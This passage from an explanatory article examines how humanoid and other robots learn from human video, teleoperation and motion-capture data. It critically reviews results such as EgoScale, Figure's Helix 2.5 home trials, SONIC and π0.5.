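| Force and touch | Sensor gloves, robot recordings or simulation | No |

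A policy trained on video of human hands may not recognize the scene when a robot's metal fingers come into view. One remedy is inpainting, in which software erases the person's arms from each frame, fills in what was probably behind them, and draws the robot's arms in the retargeted pose. The result looks like footage from the robot's own camera.

A human hand covers much of a cup and a gripper covers little, so inpainting software has to guess what the part hidden by the fingers looks like. It also has to guess which fingers go in front of the cup and which behind. A robot hand shaped like a person's hides about the same part of the cup, which leaves less to fill in.

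The movement labels also contain errors. Wang and colleagues warn that hidden fingers, misjudged distances and drift in the camera's estimated path can distort the commands that the policy learns from. They describe newer methods that reconstruct the object along with the hand. An estimate of where the bottle is and when the fingers touch it limits where the fingers can plausibly be.

Another approach, latent action learning, needs no labels on the video. One network compares a frame, *I*ₜ, with a slightly later one, *I*ₜ₊ₖ, and compresses the change between them into a short code, *z*ₜ. A second network tries to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The code is too short to hold a whole picture, so training pushes the first network to keep only what changed. A policy can then learn to predict codes from the video, and learn from a smaller set of robot recordings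 which commands each code corresponds to.

This makes far more footage usable, including video in which hand tracking fails. But the picture can change for reasons unrelated to the task. If the wearer turns their head or a cat walks past, the code may represent that instead of the hand.

A robot also senses the angle of each of its joints, which helps it when its hand is out of view. Video of people has no such readings, so Zheng and colleagues substitute a learned placeholder when training on it. For each robot, their network has separate parts that take in joint readings and put out hand commands, but the part that predicts wrist movement is shared by people and robots.

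A human shape helps a robot least in learning how much force to use from video, because even a robot with perfect human hands would have to guess how hard a person in the video gripped a bottle. Brooks's objection about touch therefore applies even more strongly to video than to teleoperation.

### Twenty thousand hours of people's hands

*EgoScale* uses 20,854 hours of human video from 9,869 scenes, covering 6,015 tasks and 43,237 objects. Earlier work mostly used tens to hundreds of hours, according to Zheng and colleagues. Only 9.5 percent of the video comes from homes, and much more comes from shops, repair services, clothing work and food businesses. *EgoScale* also uses 829 hours of tabletop video with accurate hand tracking from a headset, to compensate for the noisier estimates from ordinary cameras.

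The test robot was a wheeled humanoid with two arms, 22-DoF hands and cameras on its head and both wrists. It had to roll up a T-shirt, separate one playing card from a deck, pick up fruit with tongs, unscrew bottle caps and move liquid between tubes with a syringe. The last stage of training used 100 teleoperated recordings per task, except for the shirt, which had 20. Pretraining on human video and then on the matched recordings raised the average success rate by 54 percent over a policy that had neither kind of pretraining.

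To measure the effect of scale, Zheng and colleagues trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, without the matched recordings. The average score for task completion rose from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000, or about a tenth of the full score for each doubling of the data, and was still rising at the end. The score includes partial credit, so a robot that picked up the tongs in the fruit task and then did nothing useful would earn 0.4.

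They also measured how badly each model predicted hand and wrist movements in 2,000 human videos it had not seen. The error fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(*D*)

The fit is close (*R*² = 0.9983), although a close fit is easier to get with only five points. The paper defines *D* as the number of hours, but that can't be right, because the predicted error would then reach zero at about 3,000 hours and become negative after that. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the hours lowers it by about 0.002.

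A company can use a law like this to estimate roughly how much the next batch of video will help before paying for it. With *D* in thousands of hours, the line reaches zero at about three million hours, so it must flatten before then. Zheng and colleagues do not extrapolate beyond the range they tested.

The matched recordings mattered most when robot data was very scarce. With a single robot recording of a new task and 100 human recordings for each object, the full method scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. Models trained without the large video collection or without the matched recordings failed. But the matched set included other folding tasks, so the robot was recombining movements it had been trained on.

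These tests measure skill but give little evidence of how the robot would perform in new places. The researchers fixed the robot's base and torso, tested it at a table, and used an image overlay to put the objects in nearly the same starting positions for each policy. They ran ten to sixteen trials per trained policy.

In one experiment, the researchers removed the finger movements from the human data and kept only the wrist. The robot did worse on every task, especially those that need precise finger movements. It gripped the tongs too weakly or closed its hand too early. Predicting fingertip positions and then converting them to joint angles worked better but was unreliable, because small fingertip errors produced implausible hand poses. So the finger detail in the human data is useful, and a robot hand with many joints can use more of it.

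In the other experiment, they moved the same pretraining to a Unitree G1, which has shorter arms and three-fingered hands with 7 DoF. Its tasks were to put a pen in a bin and plates in a rack. Human pretraining improved its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both, even though the finger labels came from a 22-DoF hand. So a robot hand that only loosely matches a person's can still benefit a lot. The G1 still needed its own recordings in the second stage. It also has two arms and a camera on its head, so the experiment doesn't show what a robot with a very different body would gain.

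### Walking through a flat without robot data

All of the robots above learned partly from robot recordings. In 2025, Figure reported that its robots could walk through cluttered rooms on instructions such as "go to the fridge" after training only on egocentric video, without any robot recordings. The same announcement, *Project Go-Big*, described a plan to film people in homes belonging to Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 residential units.

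This worked without robot data largely because navigation avoids most of the correspondence problem. The network output a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turning, all of which can be recovered fairly directly from the path of the camera on a person's head. A separate controller can turn them into steps, and the network doesn't have to predict finger movements or forces.

For the same reason, the result is little evidence for legs. A wheeled robot could follow the same velocity commands wherever the floor is level. The useful resemblance to a person was the camera's height. Figure gave no success rate for the walks and did not claim to have taught the robot any manipulation this way.

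Learning hand work without robot recordings is much harder, because the policy has to get contact right with no practice on its own hardware. It relies on the conversion described above, in which software tracks the hands, retargets the movements and paints the robot into the images, so that each video fully imitates a robot recording. Every mistake in those steps reaches the robot uncorrected. Collecting four hours of robot data was a small burden for Zheng and colleagues by comparison, and without that data their attempts at new tasks with a single robot recording failed.

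### Index and Helix 2.5

Figure later began collecting its own video. *Introducing Index* describes the company's app, which pays people to film themselves doing chores or paid work. By the announcement, the app had 264,000 downloads in 108 countries, and contributors had uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned 15 million dollars, or about 94 cents a video. The company says it tried buying data first, but sellers couldn't provide enough at the quality and variety it wanted.

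The app was taking in 30 minutes of video every second, enough to match the hours in the whole *EgoScale* collection in about half a day. Much of that video is presumably never used to train the robot, because Figure filters it for quality, checks for fraud, discards near-duplicates and rebalances the mix of tasks before writing captions. For each 1,000 hours, Index has 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places, while *EgoScale* averages about 290 tasks, 2,070 objects and 470 scenes. The two teams may count places differently, but a larger collection isn't necessarily more varied.

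Figure trained Helix 2.5 on Index and announced the results on 17 September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data, and had its Figure 03 robots tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. Adcock (2026) posted four hours of footage, which is harder to stage than a two-minute clip. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of Figure's write-up, repeats its counts.

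| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make the bed | Both pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

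Figure's text gives the lower overall success rate as 9 percent, but its chart shows 8, which matches the counts. The difference is far too large to be luck with either number. Under the strict rules, a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety, and the robot had one minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel.

Both success rates count only complete chores, so they are lower than the robot's success rates on single objects, and the ratio between them is larger. If each towel succeeded or failed independently, a 62 percent chance of folding all four would mean about an 89 percent chance for each towel, compared with about 54 percent for the policy without Index. For toys, the chances are about 94 percent with Index and 81 percent without. On this rough estimate, the human video cut failures per towel from nearly half to about one in nine, a large improvement but less startling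 than a sixfold one.

Both policies in the comparison had the same design, task-specific data and tests, and differed only in whether they were pretrained on Index. But the policy without Index started from random weights. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese account of the experiment, notes that the previous version, Helix 02, had started from an existing model of images and text. The test therefore shows that pretraining on human video is much better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than the pretraining Figure used before, or than an equal effort spent on recording robots.

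In Figure's partial comparison, Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific data as Helix 02 did for a comparable behaviour (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). Helix 02 had the advantage of learning in the place where it would work, so the saving is probably real.

Figure calls the results "zero-shot", a term that usually means doing something without any examples of it. Here the homes were new scenes and the objects were new, but the tasks were not. The robots had trained on all three chores with data from other places, and Figure used a separate version of the model for each chore. The company used an AI model, and then people, to check that the test toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data.

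The human video also contained a lot of footage of the chores. Each of the three made up at most 1.90 percent of Index, which Figure gives as evidence that the model learned something broader than folding towels. But Index is very large. Contributors were uploading about 35 minutes of video a second by October, and at that rate 1.90 percent of a day's uploads would be more than 900 hours.

The company also reports a scaling law. It trained four models on one, two, four and eight portions of Index and kept everything else the same. Each doubling lowered the error in predicting the robot's next movement, and the results from the three smaller amounts predicted the result from the largest to within 0.54 percent of the total change. This agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found on a different robot with different video, which makes both results more credible. Neither law predicts how many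 beds a robot will make correctly. Figure tested only one amount of pretraining in the homes, so its results don't show whether ten times the video would raise 56 percent to 60 or to 90.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the human-like body from that of the data, because every trial used a Figure 03. A wheeled robot with grippers, trained on the same videos and tested in the same 30 homes, might have done worse at reaching around a bed in a narrow room but just as well with the toys.

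Other roboticists were less impressed, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Its writer thought the 30 homes still looked like well-lit show flats. Nikolai Ensslen, who founded a company that makes motion-control systems for robots, took the numbers as proof that imitation learning does not generalize. In his view, a system generalizes only if it works every time in a new place. That seems too strict, since it treats reliability as part of generalization. A robot that succeeds at least once in each of 30 unfamiliar homes, as Figure says its robots did, has carried something over from its training, even if it isn't yet reliable.

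Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, accepted that distinction but wrote that useful work is generalization plus reliability. Of the 420 attempts, 183 failed. His company sells a competing home robot and reports that its own policy folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 percent. That test counted garments one at a time, so it should be compared with Figure's estimated 89 percent per towel rather than its 62 percent per load. At 99.1 percent per towel, a robot would finish a load of four about 96 times in 100. In a home with children and glassware, some failures will also be spills and breakages that a person has to clean up.

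## Teleoperation and whole-body motion data

Teleoperation supplies the commands and joint readings that video of people lacks, because the operator does the task with the robot's body. But the operator's ability to control the robot limits the quality of the recordings.

### Leader arms, headsets and exoskeletons

For a robot that consists only of arms, the simplest method is to give the operator a second pair, called leader arms, which are light copies of the robot's own with the same joints in the same order. As the operator moves them by hand, sensors read the angle of each joint, and the robot's follower arms match those angles many times a second. This needs no retargeting, and it works for arms that look nothing like a person's.

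An operator can't control a whole humanoid by moving a copy of it, since nobody could hold up and steer a full-size copy with legs. According to *SPOT* (2026), a paper on humanoid teleoperation, researchers instead use motion capture, exoskeletons and, increasingly, virtual-reality (VR) headsets. An exoskeleton is a frame that the operator wears, with a sensor at each joint. If it has motors too, it can push back when the robot touches something, but it is heavy and awkward to calibrate.

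An operator with a headset looks through the robot's cameras while handheld controllers or trackers follow their wrists. Software then has to allow for the robot's size. *ExtremControl* (2026), a system from two American universities, measures the hand's position from the shoulder and scales it by arm length:

*x*ᵣ = (*ℓ*ᵣ/*ℓ*ₕ)·*x*ₕ

Here *x* is the hand's position, *ℓ* is the length of the arm, and the subscripts stand for robot and human. If the operator's arm is 70 centimetres long and the robot's is 50, a 14-centimetre movement becomes a 10-centimetre one.

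A human-like body makes this kind of control natural, even without legs, because the operator's left hand moves the robot's left hand and turning the head turns the camera. The Maniformer team's *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), published on the website of the robot maker AgiBot, measures how much time that saves. Operators picked an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds when they controlled every body part with hand controllers, switching between modes. Leaving the waist to software cut it to 26.7 seconds, and steering the base and head with the headset cut it to 16.7.

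Human-like arms can be a handicap at a table. Maniformer used geometric models of 25 two-armed robots to calculate what share of the directions a task might require each arm could point a tool in. With the table at the best height for each type, humanoid arms managed 52 percent of the downward directions, against 63 percent for wheeled robots with a lift and 80 percent for arms mounted on the table. A waist makes up for much of this, since letting the shoulder shift by up to 15 centimetres enlarged the area an arm could reach by a factor of 3.4 to 5.5. The calculation ignores collisions, but Maniformer comes from AgiBot, which sells humanoids and has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses.

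### Delay, touch and balance

An operator who sees the robot's hand move after a delay will overshoot, wait and correct. In a simulated test by the Maniformer team, operators took about 13 seconds to reach a two-centimetre target with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds added, and about 62 seconds with 800 milliseconds added. Reducing the total delay below roughly 100 milliseconds made little further difference.

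Most humanoid systems have been well above that. *ExtremControl* compares ten earlier ones, using their published videos, and puts their delays at between 178 and more than 700 milliseconds. Part of the delay comes from how the motors follow commands. A joint's motor usually behaves like a spring that pulls the joint towards the commanded angle, plus a damper that resists movement:

*τ* = *k*ₚ(*q*′ − *q*) + *k*ᵥ(*η·v*′ − *v*)

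*τ* is the torque, *q* and *v* are the joint's angle and speed, and *q*′ and *v*′ are the commanded ones. The constants *k*ₚ and *k*ᵥ set the strength of the spring and the damper. The setting *η*, between 0 and 1, determines how far the damper allows for the speed the operator wants. At *η* = 0 it resists all movement, including the intended movement. When the operator's hand moves at a steady speed, the joint therefore trails behind it, at the distance where the spring's pull balances the damper's drag. Ignoring any load, *k*ₚ(*q*′ − *q*) = *k*ᵥ(1 − *η*)*v*, and dividing the gap by the speed gives the delay:

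delay = (1 − *η*)·*k*ᵥ/*k*ₚ

If *k*ᵥ/*k*ₚ is 0.1 seconds, the delay is 100 milliseconds at *η* = 0 and 30 at *η* = 0.7. Setting *η* to 1 would remove the delay in theory, but commands arrive in steps, so the joint would overshoot. With this and other changes, *ExtremControl* reached a total delay of 54 milliseconds, fast enough for an operator to return ping-pong balls with a Unitree G1. *Teleopit* (2026), another humanoid system, reports 50 to 150 milliseconds over Wi-Fi.

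Legs make delay harder to remove, because a walking controller works better with a short preview of the operator's movement, which means the robot has to execute that movement late. *OpenHLM* (2026) describes tests of this trade-off. With no preview, the robot stuttered and stamped its feet as it walked. With 0.6 seconds of preview, operators struggled, and a policy trained on their recordings completed only 13 percent of its task on average. The test covered one task, with 40 recordings per setting. A statically stable wheeled base avoids the trade-off because it has no footsteps to plan.

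Most operators also feel nothing when the robot touches something. If the motors hold rigidly to the commanded path, a small error produces a large force. Maniformer compared stiff control with control that yields under pressure by having an experienced operator open a door 30 times with each. Stiff control succeeded in 83 percent of attempts, with a peak force of 120 newtons on a representative run. Yielding control succeeded every time and peaked at 35 newtons. This improvement didn't require giving the operator a sense of touch, but yielding control doesn't add touch data to the recordings.

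Policies also learn flaws in the operator's demonstrations. In the Maniformer experiments, when 80 percent of a clean training set was replaced with recordings that contained pauses and detours, the policy reproduced about 90 percent of the extra distance and took 29 percent longer to finish. Operators may also act on information the robot lacks. In another test, a block lay outside the robot's view, and operators who already knew where it was reached for it with the nearer hand. A policy trained on those recordings chose the correct hand about half the time, no better than guessing. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy learned to do the same and chose correctly in all 30 trials.

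### How a robot learns to move its whole body

An operator's headset and handheld controllers give only the positions of the head and hands, so the robot's whole-body controller has to compute how the rest of the body moves. Engineers used to write that controller by hand, but the newer method trains it on recordings of people moving. A human-like body helps learning most directly in this kind of training.

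*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. The NVIDIA team started with about 700 hours of motion capture of performers walking, dancing, fighting, gesturing and using tools. They retargeted each movement to the G1's joints with the kind of optimization that turns a person's finger positions into a robot hand's angles. They then discarded movements the robot couldn't carry out, such as activities done sitting down and stair climbing, the movement for which a building most clearly requires legs. That left 611 hours, or about 110 million frames at 50 a second.

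The controller learns in simulation by trial and error. At each step it receives the next few frames of a recorded movement and the state of the simulated robot's joints, and it outputs target angles for the motors. It is rewarded for matching the recorded pose and speed, and penalized for jerky or unstable movement. The simulator varies physical properties and occasionally pushes the robot so that the controller learns to recover. Each frame supplies its own target, so nobody has to write separate rewards for walking, crouching and turning.

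The largest controller has 42 million parameters and took a week to train on 128 processors. Luo and colleagues then tested it on a real G1, where it completed 123 of 124 movements. The feet were the least accurate part, averaging 54 millimetres from their targets, compared with 29 in simulation. The upper body stayed within 22 millimetres. Foot errors of about five centimetres matter much more on a narrow step than on an open floor.

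Luo and colleagues also compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a controller trained only to walk while the arms do something else. Across commanded speeds up to five metres a second, SONIC stayed upright in 98.5 percent of simulated runs and OpenHomie in 43 percent. But OpenHomie's failures were concentrated above two metres a second, faster than a brisk human walk. At the speeds needed in a warehouse or kitchen, a controller can walk without this much human data. The recordings are more useful for teaching varied postures, such as squatting, kneeling and crawling.

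Other programs can command the controller. SONIC compresses each desired movement into a code of 64 numbers, whether the movement comes from a headset, a video or a VLA. The slower VLA outputs the code and 14 hand angles, and the controller keeps the robot balanced. On five tasks, with 10 to 20 trials of each test, the combination succeeded 75 percent of the time on average. In the hardest task, the robot had to pick up a can, walk to a bin, open the lid by stepping on its pedal and throw the can in. It succeeded in six of ten trials, but never when the VLA predicted body poses instead of codes.

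Figure built the lowest layer of Helix 02 in much the same way. It trained a 10-million-parameter network on more than 1,000 hours of retargeted human motion, in over 200,000 parallel simulations. If each simulation runs at normal speed, an hour of training gives the network about 23 years of practice. The network sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second and replaces 109,504 lines of handwritten code. Above it are the two networks of the original Helix, and the faster one now controls the whole body, not only the upper half. In Figure's main demonstration, a four-minute run, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher and closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full.

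A wheeled humanoid could use the arm and torso movements in such recordings, but a machine with one or three arms could use very little of them. Motion capture therefore supports the human body plan more strongly than everyday video does, because it trains joints directly and covers legs as well as arms. But it is useful only for balance and posture, because the recordings contain few objects and no information about how hard to grip them.

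### Adding people's recordings to the robot's

Two studies of the G1 tested how well recordings of people can supplement a small amount of teleoperation. *HuGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies that command SONIC's controller in two stages. The first stage used 1,670 hours of data collected without a physical robot, about 1,350 from people wearing cameras and the rest from simulated robots. The second stage added 418 hours of real G1 recordings.

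In simulation, this pretraining raised average success on seven tasks from 58 to 67 percent for one design and from 60 to 65 percent for another. A third design got slightly worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how it received the robot's joint readings.

The only task in the physical test was to walk to a table, pick up a bottle of cola, carry it to a bin, crouch and put it in. All the policies trained on 110 teleoperated recordings of the task, about 50 minutes in total. Some also trained on 400 recordings of people doing it.

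| Recordings of the task | Successes in 30 trials |
|---|---|
| 110 from the robot | 13 (43%) |
| The same, plus 400 from people | 18 (60%) |
| The same, with robot hands drawn over the people's | 20 (67%) |

The direction of the difference is encouraging, but if the human recordings had no effect, a gap as wide as the one between 13 and 20 would still occur about one time in eight. The gap between 18 and 20 is not meaningful. Five of the ten failures in the best condition happened during the grasp, and Liu and colleagues partly blame the weight of the robot's hands, which upset its balance. They wanted fewer teleoperated recordings because joints overheated during collection and sometimes shut the robot down.

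Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, built a system called EgoHumanoid to test whether human demonstrations could cover places the robot had never visited. For each of four tasks, they collected 100 recordings from a teleoperated G1 in a laboratory and 300 from people in other settings, such as homes and shops. The people wore a headset, a camera and five body trackers. The G1 is only 1.3 metres tall, so software redrew each image as it would look from the robot's height. The software also reduced people's movements to what the robot could use: changes in wrist position, simple commands such as "forward" or "squat", and open or closed hands.

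In places where only people had recorded data, the policy trained on both human and robot data scored 82 percent, and the policy trained only on robot data scored 31 percent. In the laboratory, they scored 78 and 59 percent. These scores include partial credit for each completed stage, so the next table shows the share of 20 trials in which the robot finished the last stage.

| Task, in places only people had recorded | Robot recordings only | Human recordings only | Both |
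|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pillow on a bed | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Put rubbish through the hole in a bin | 45% | 80% | 75% |
| Carry a toy to another table | 0% | 35% | 55% |
| Put a toy in a cart and push it away | 5% | 0% | 50% |

For the two easier tasks, human recordings were enough, with no robot data on the task. The cart task shows why teleoperation remains necessary. Few policies trained on only one source could grasp the toy, but combining human data for the routes with robot data for the grip produced a successful grasp in 60 percent of trials.

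The policy had trained on people's video of these places, though they were new to the robot. Shi and colleagues ran one test, of the rubbish task, in a place that no recording covered. The policy scored 57.5 percent with robot data alone, 75 percent with human recordings from one place added, and 82.5 percent with the same number of recordings spread over three places. The 7.5-point difference between the last two scores rests on a few trials, so the test is better evidence for using human recordings than for spreading them over more places.

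Human recordings were also quicker to collect, averaging 40 seconds each against 62 for teleoperation. They saved over half the time for the pillow but only an eighth for the cart, where a person also has to push something heavy. Faster recording is a smaller advantage than not having to bring a robot.

### A hundred operators and 100,000 years

Hours of teleoperation are fairly easy to buy. A hundred operators who each record six productive hours a day would match the 20,854 hours of human video in *EgoScale* in about 35 days. They would probably use screens rather than VR headsets, because in Maniformer's tests people worked for about an hour at a screen before they felt discomfort, compared with about 19 minutes in a headset.

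Matching the variety would be much harder. The *EgoScale* video comes from 9,869 scenes, so each of the hundred robots would have to move to a new one nearly three times a day. Every robot would also have to keep working through those 35 days even though joints overheat and hands wear out, so varied places and working robots are harder to find than operators' time.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes this shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to go through the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, collected in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to get a general-purpose robot trained on an equally large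 dataset.

The comparison describes the gap in 2025 better than it predicts how long the gap will take to close. The Maniformer team analysed 207,030 hours of collection, or nearly 24 years, so the one-year figure is already out of date. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. Forty thousand operators recording six hours every day could produce that in ten years, for about 23 billion dollars in wages at the 26 dollars an hour assumed earlier for warehouse labour. That is a vast sum, but enough money and robots could close the gap. Video of people accumulates faster. *HumanNet* (2026) describes a million hours, and Figure's app, at the 30 minutes a second the company reported, would pass 876 million hours in about 55 years.

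A robot also doesn't need to start from nothing, because a VLA's underlying model has already trained on text and images. Nobody knows how much robot data it needs on top of that. This uncertainty is the weakest point in both Goldberg's estimate and any optimistic reply to it.

Goldberg expected little from video, because software can't recover exact finger movements from flat images. But imprecise labels still improved the robots a great deal in the results from Zheng and colleagues and from Figure's 30 homes, which is evidence against the strong form of that view. His view of simulation has held up better. He argued that it works for walking, flying and backflips but is unreliable for handling objects, where tiny errors in friction or shape decide the outcome. Whole-body controllers fit this pattern, although Boston Dynamics' training of the Atlas hand suggests simulation can teach some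 finger skills too.

The disagreement is mainly about timing. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, said the problem of general-purpose humanoids was a few years from being solved, according to Scientific American. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually prevail, but he doubts that investors will wait. He would combine learned policies with conventional engineering, put robots to work at narrow jobs and collect data from that work. His example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded and whose machines sorted over 100 million parcels in four years and recorded 22 years' worth of data.

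The example supports his plan for getting reliable robots into service. It is weaker evidence that the data will help with other jobs, because a robot learns little about kitchens from 22 years of parcel data. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich set out the same dispute over whether robots need more data or more engineering. If varied experience matters most, both camps need robots that can work in many places.

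### Giving people the robot's hand

Another way to collect data in varied places is to bring only a copy of the robot's gripper. A person uses this handheld gripper, which carries the same kind of camera as the robot's wrist, to pick up cups or open drawers. The robot can use the recorded distance between the jaws directly as a command. The camera's path gives the wrist's movement, and the images show robot fingers, so nobody has to edit out a human hand. In most video training, by contrast, software adapts the person's movements to the robot afterwards.

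Gloves like the one from Pulkit Agrawal's group do the same for hands with more fingers, and that glove also records touch. A milder version copies only the sensors, as Zheng and colleagues did for their matched recordings.

Handheld grippers weaken one argument for human-like hands, because a robot with two plain jaws can learn from people in ordinary homes if they also work with two plain jaws. However, as Shi and colleagues note, the recordings are tied to one shape of gripper. If the maker changes the jaws, some of the recordings become less useful, whereas video of bare hands can be retargeted to the new design. The method also records nothing about legs or balance, and a person may move the gripper in ways the robot's arm can't follow. People also do some tasks differently with a gripper, and give up on others they could do with their fingers.

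### Remote experts in the home

1X plans to gather varied training data for its NEO robot by collecting it in customers' homes. According to 1X's *NEO Home Robot Order Today*, an owner can schedule a company "Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't know, which gets the work done and helps NEO learn. The operators wear VR headsets, as Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports, and the robot isn't allowed to pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp. 1X promised to ship the first robots in 2026, and Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of that year as the target.

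Teleoperating robots in their owners' homes is a close to ideal source of data. Each home is a new scene with its own objects, the owner provides the place, and the sessions concentrate on the chores that the policy can't do. But the operator is farther away than in a laboratory, so the network adds to the delay, and the policy will learn any hesitation that causes.

Teleoperation is expensive to provide as a service because every hour of help requires an hour of an operator's wages. NEO's monthly rent would pay for about 19 hours of an operator's time at 26 dollars an hour, with nothing left for the robot. 1X therefore needs robots that learn quickly or operators who cost much less. An article in The Robot Report recommends the second option, with the remote worker sold as the product and the robot serving as that person's body in homes, hotels and care facilities. This business would depend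 more on wage differences between places than on progress in AI.

Early buyers must also agree to let 1X staff see into their homes through the robot's cameras, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. The article quotes the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as saying, "If we don’t have your data, we can’t improve the product". Owners can mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people's faces. Both settings reduce what the company can learn, and Børnich describes the choice as a sliding scale, on which households that share more data get a more capable robot.

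## Whether a human-like body improves generalization

The data that 1X collects in one customer's home will help the next customer only if what the robot learns carries over to a kitchen it has never entered. If a robot clears a gravy boat from a stranger's table, its success could have several explanations. A pretrained image-and-text model may have linked the words "gravy boat" to the object. The policy may have practiced grasping similar things through varied data from this robot or others. Or the robot's body may resemble a person's closely enough for the policy to learn the movement from video of people.

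Companies that show humanoids working in unfamiliar places rarely separate these explanations. Figure, for example, tested Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes using the same robot throughout. Robots that don't look human provide better evidence about the body's effect, because they show how well a policy can generalize without a human-like shape.

### Wheels and grippers in unfamiliar homes

In 2025, the year before Figure's test, Physical Intelligence used wheeled robots to tidy homes that were not in their training data. The robots were controlled by a VLA called π0.5, which Black, Brown and colleagues describe in *π0.5*. Each robot had a wheeled base, a torso that moved up and down, and two six-joint arms with parallel grippers. In three real homes, the robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, with ten trials of each task. The researchers report consistent success,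 but they gave credit for each completed step, while Figure counted only finished chores. The robots failed with some drawer handles, and sometimes a robot kept opening and closing the same drawer.

The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in about 100 homes, but these supplied only 2.4 percent of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from arms fixed to surfaces in other homes, from many kinds of laboratory robot, and from images and text on the web. This is cross-embodiment training on a large scale. To use one network for different robots, Black and colleagues made every robot's command list as long as the longest one and filled the unused entries with zeros.

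They then retrained the model with parts of the training data removed and tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Removing the data from either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots made the robots much worse at chores, and removing both was worse still. Removing the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but the robots became much worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object on request. The test probably understates how much the web data helped, because even the version trained without it started from a pretrained image-and-text model.

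Another experiment varied the number of homes and other locations in the wheeled robots' data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of training examples the same. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the robot did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. A policy trained in the test rooms but without the data from other sources did much worse.

These tests show that a robot can tidy a new home without legs, fingers or video of people. They all used the same kind of body, so they can't show whether a humanoid would have done better.

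### Fourteen hours of human video

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 conference paper, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues added video of people to the same model's training data. Their robots were ARX arms with grippers, some on mobile bases. The 14 hours of video came from people who wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist and repeated each task a few hundred times.

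Software tracked 17 points on each hand and used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to calculate one position and orientation, which stood in for the gripper's. The researchers did not retarget the fingers or paint robot arms into the images. The software did not estimate when the gripper should open or close, because that is hard to judge from a person's hand, so the policy could learn this only from robots. In other respects, the training treated people as one more kind of robot. The final training mixture was half human video and half robot recordings of the most similar task.

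For each task, the video showed something that the robot recordings did not.

| Task | Robot recordings | Only in the human video | Score without video | Score with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | Other homes | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | Other homes | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | Rubbish and tableware | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
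| Sort eggs into cartons | Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores count only complete successes. The table-clearing score is the share of nine objects that end up in the right place, so the gain is about one more object per table. The egg score is sorting accuracy. Random sorting would get half the eggs right, so the robot without video did little better than chance.

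Kareer and colleagues ran 20 to 40 trials per experiment, enough to be confident about the spice rack result but not about the gain in table clearing. Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data, found something similar in *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?* (2026). When they had few robot recordings, adding a small number of human ones nearly doubled performance in unfamiliar places but slightly reduced it in familiar ones.

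### Why the video helped only some models

To find out where the gains came from, Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with six versions of the model. One had been pretrained only on images and text. Four had also been trained on 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the variety of scenes and tasks in the company's ARX data. The last was trained on recordings from many other robots as well.

Human video did not help the versions with no robot pretraining or with 25 percent of it. It helped greatly at 75 and 100 percent, and most when the pretraining included other robots. On the dresser task, the video gave no gain up to 50 percent and may have done harm. Making the video useful therefore required broad robot experience in addition to the image-and-text model.

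The researchers also plotted the numbers that the network computes internally for each scene on a two-dimensional map. The human and robot examples formed separate clusters with little pretraining but overlapped with broad pretraining. Every version had trained on the same human video, so the change came from the robot data. A plausible explanation is that a network with experience of many scenes and robots represents "putting the clip in the organizer" in much the same way whether a human or a robot does it. The maps don't prove that this overlap causes the better performance, since both could result from better pretraining.

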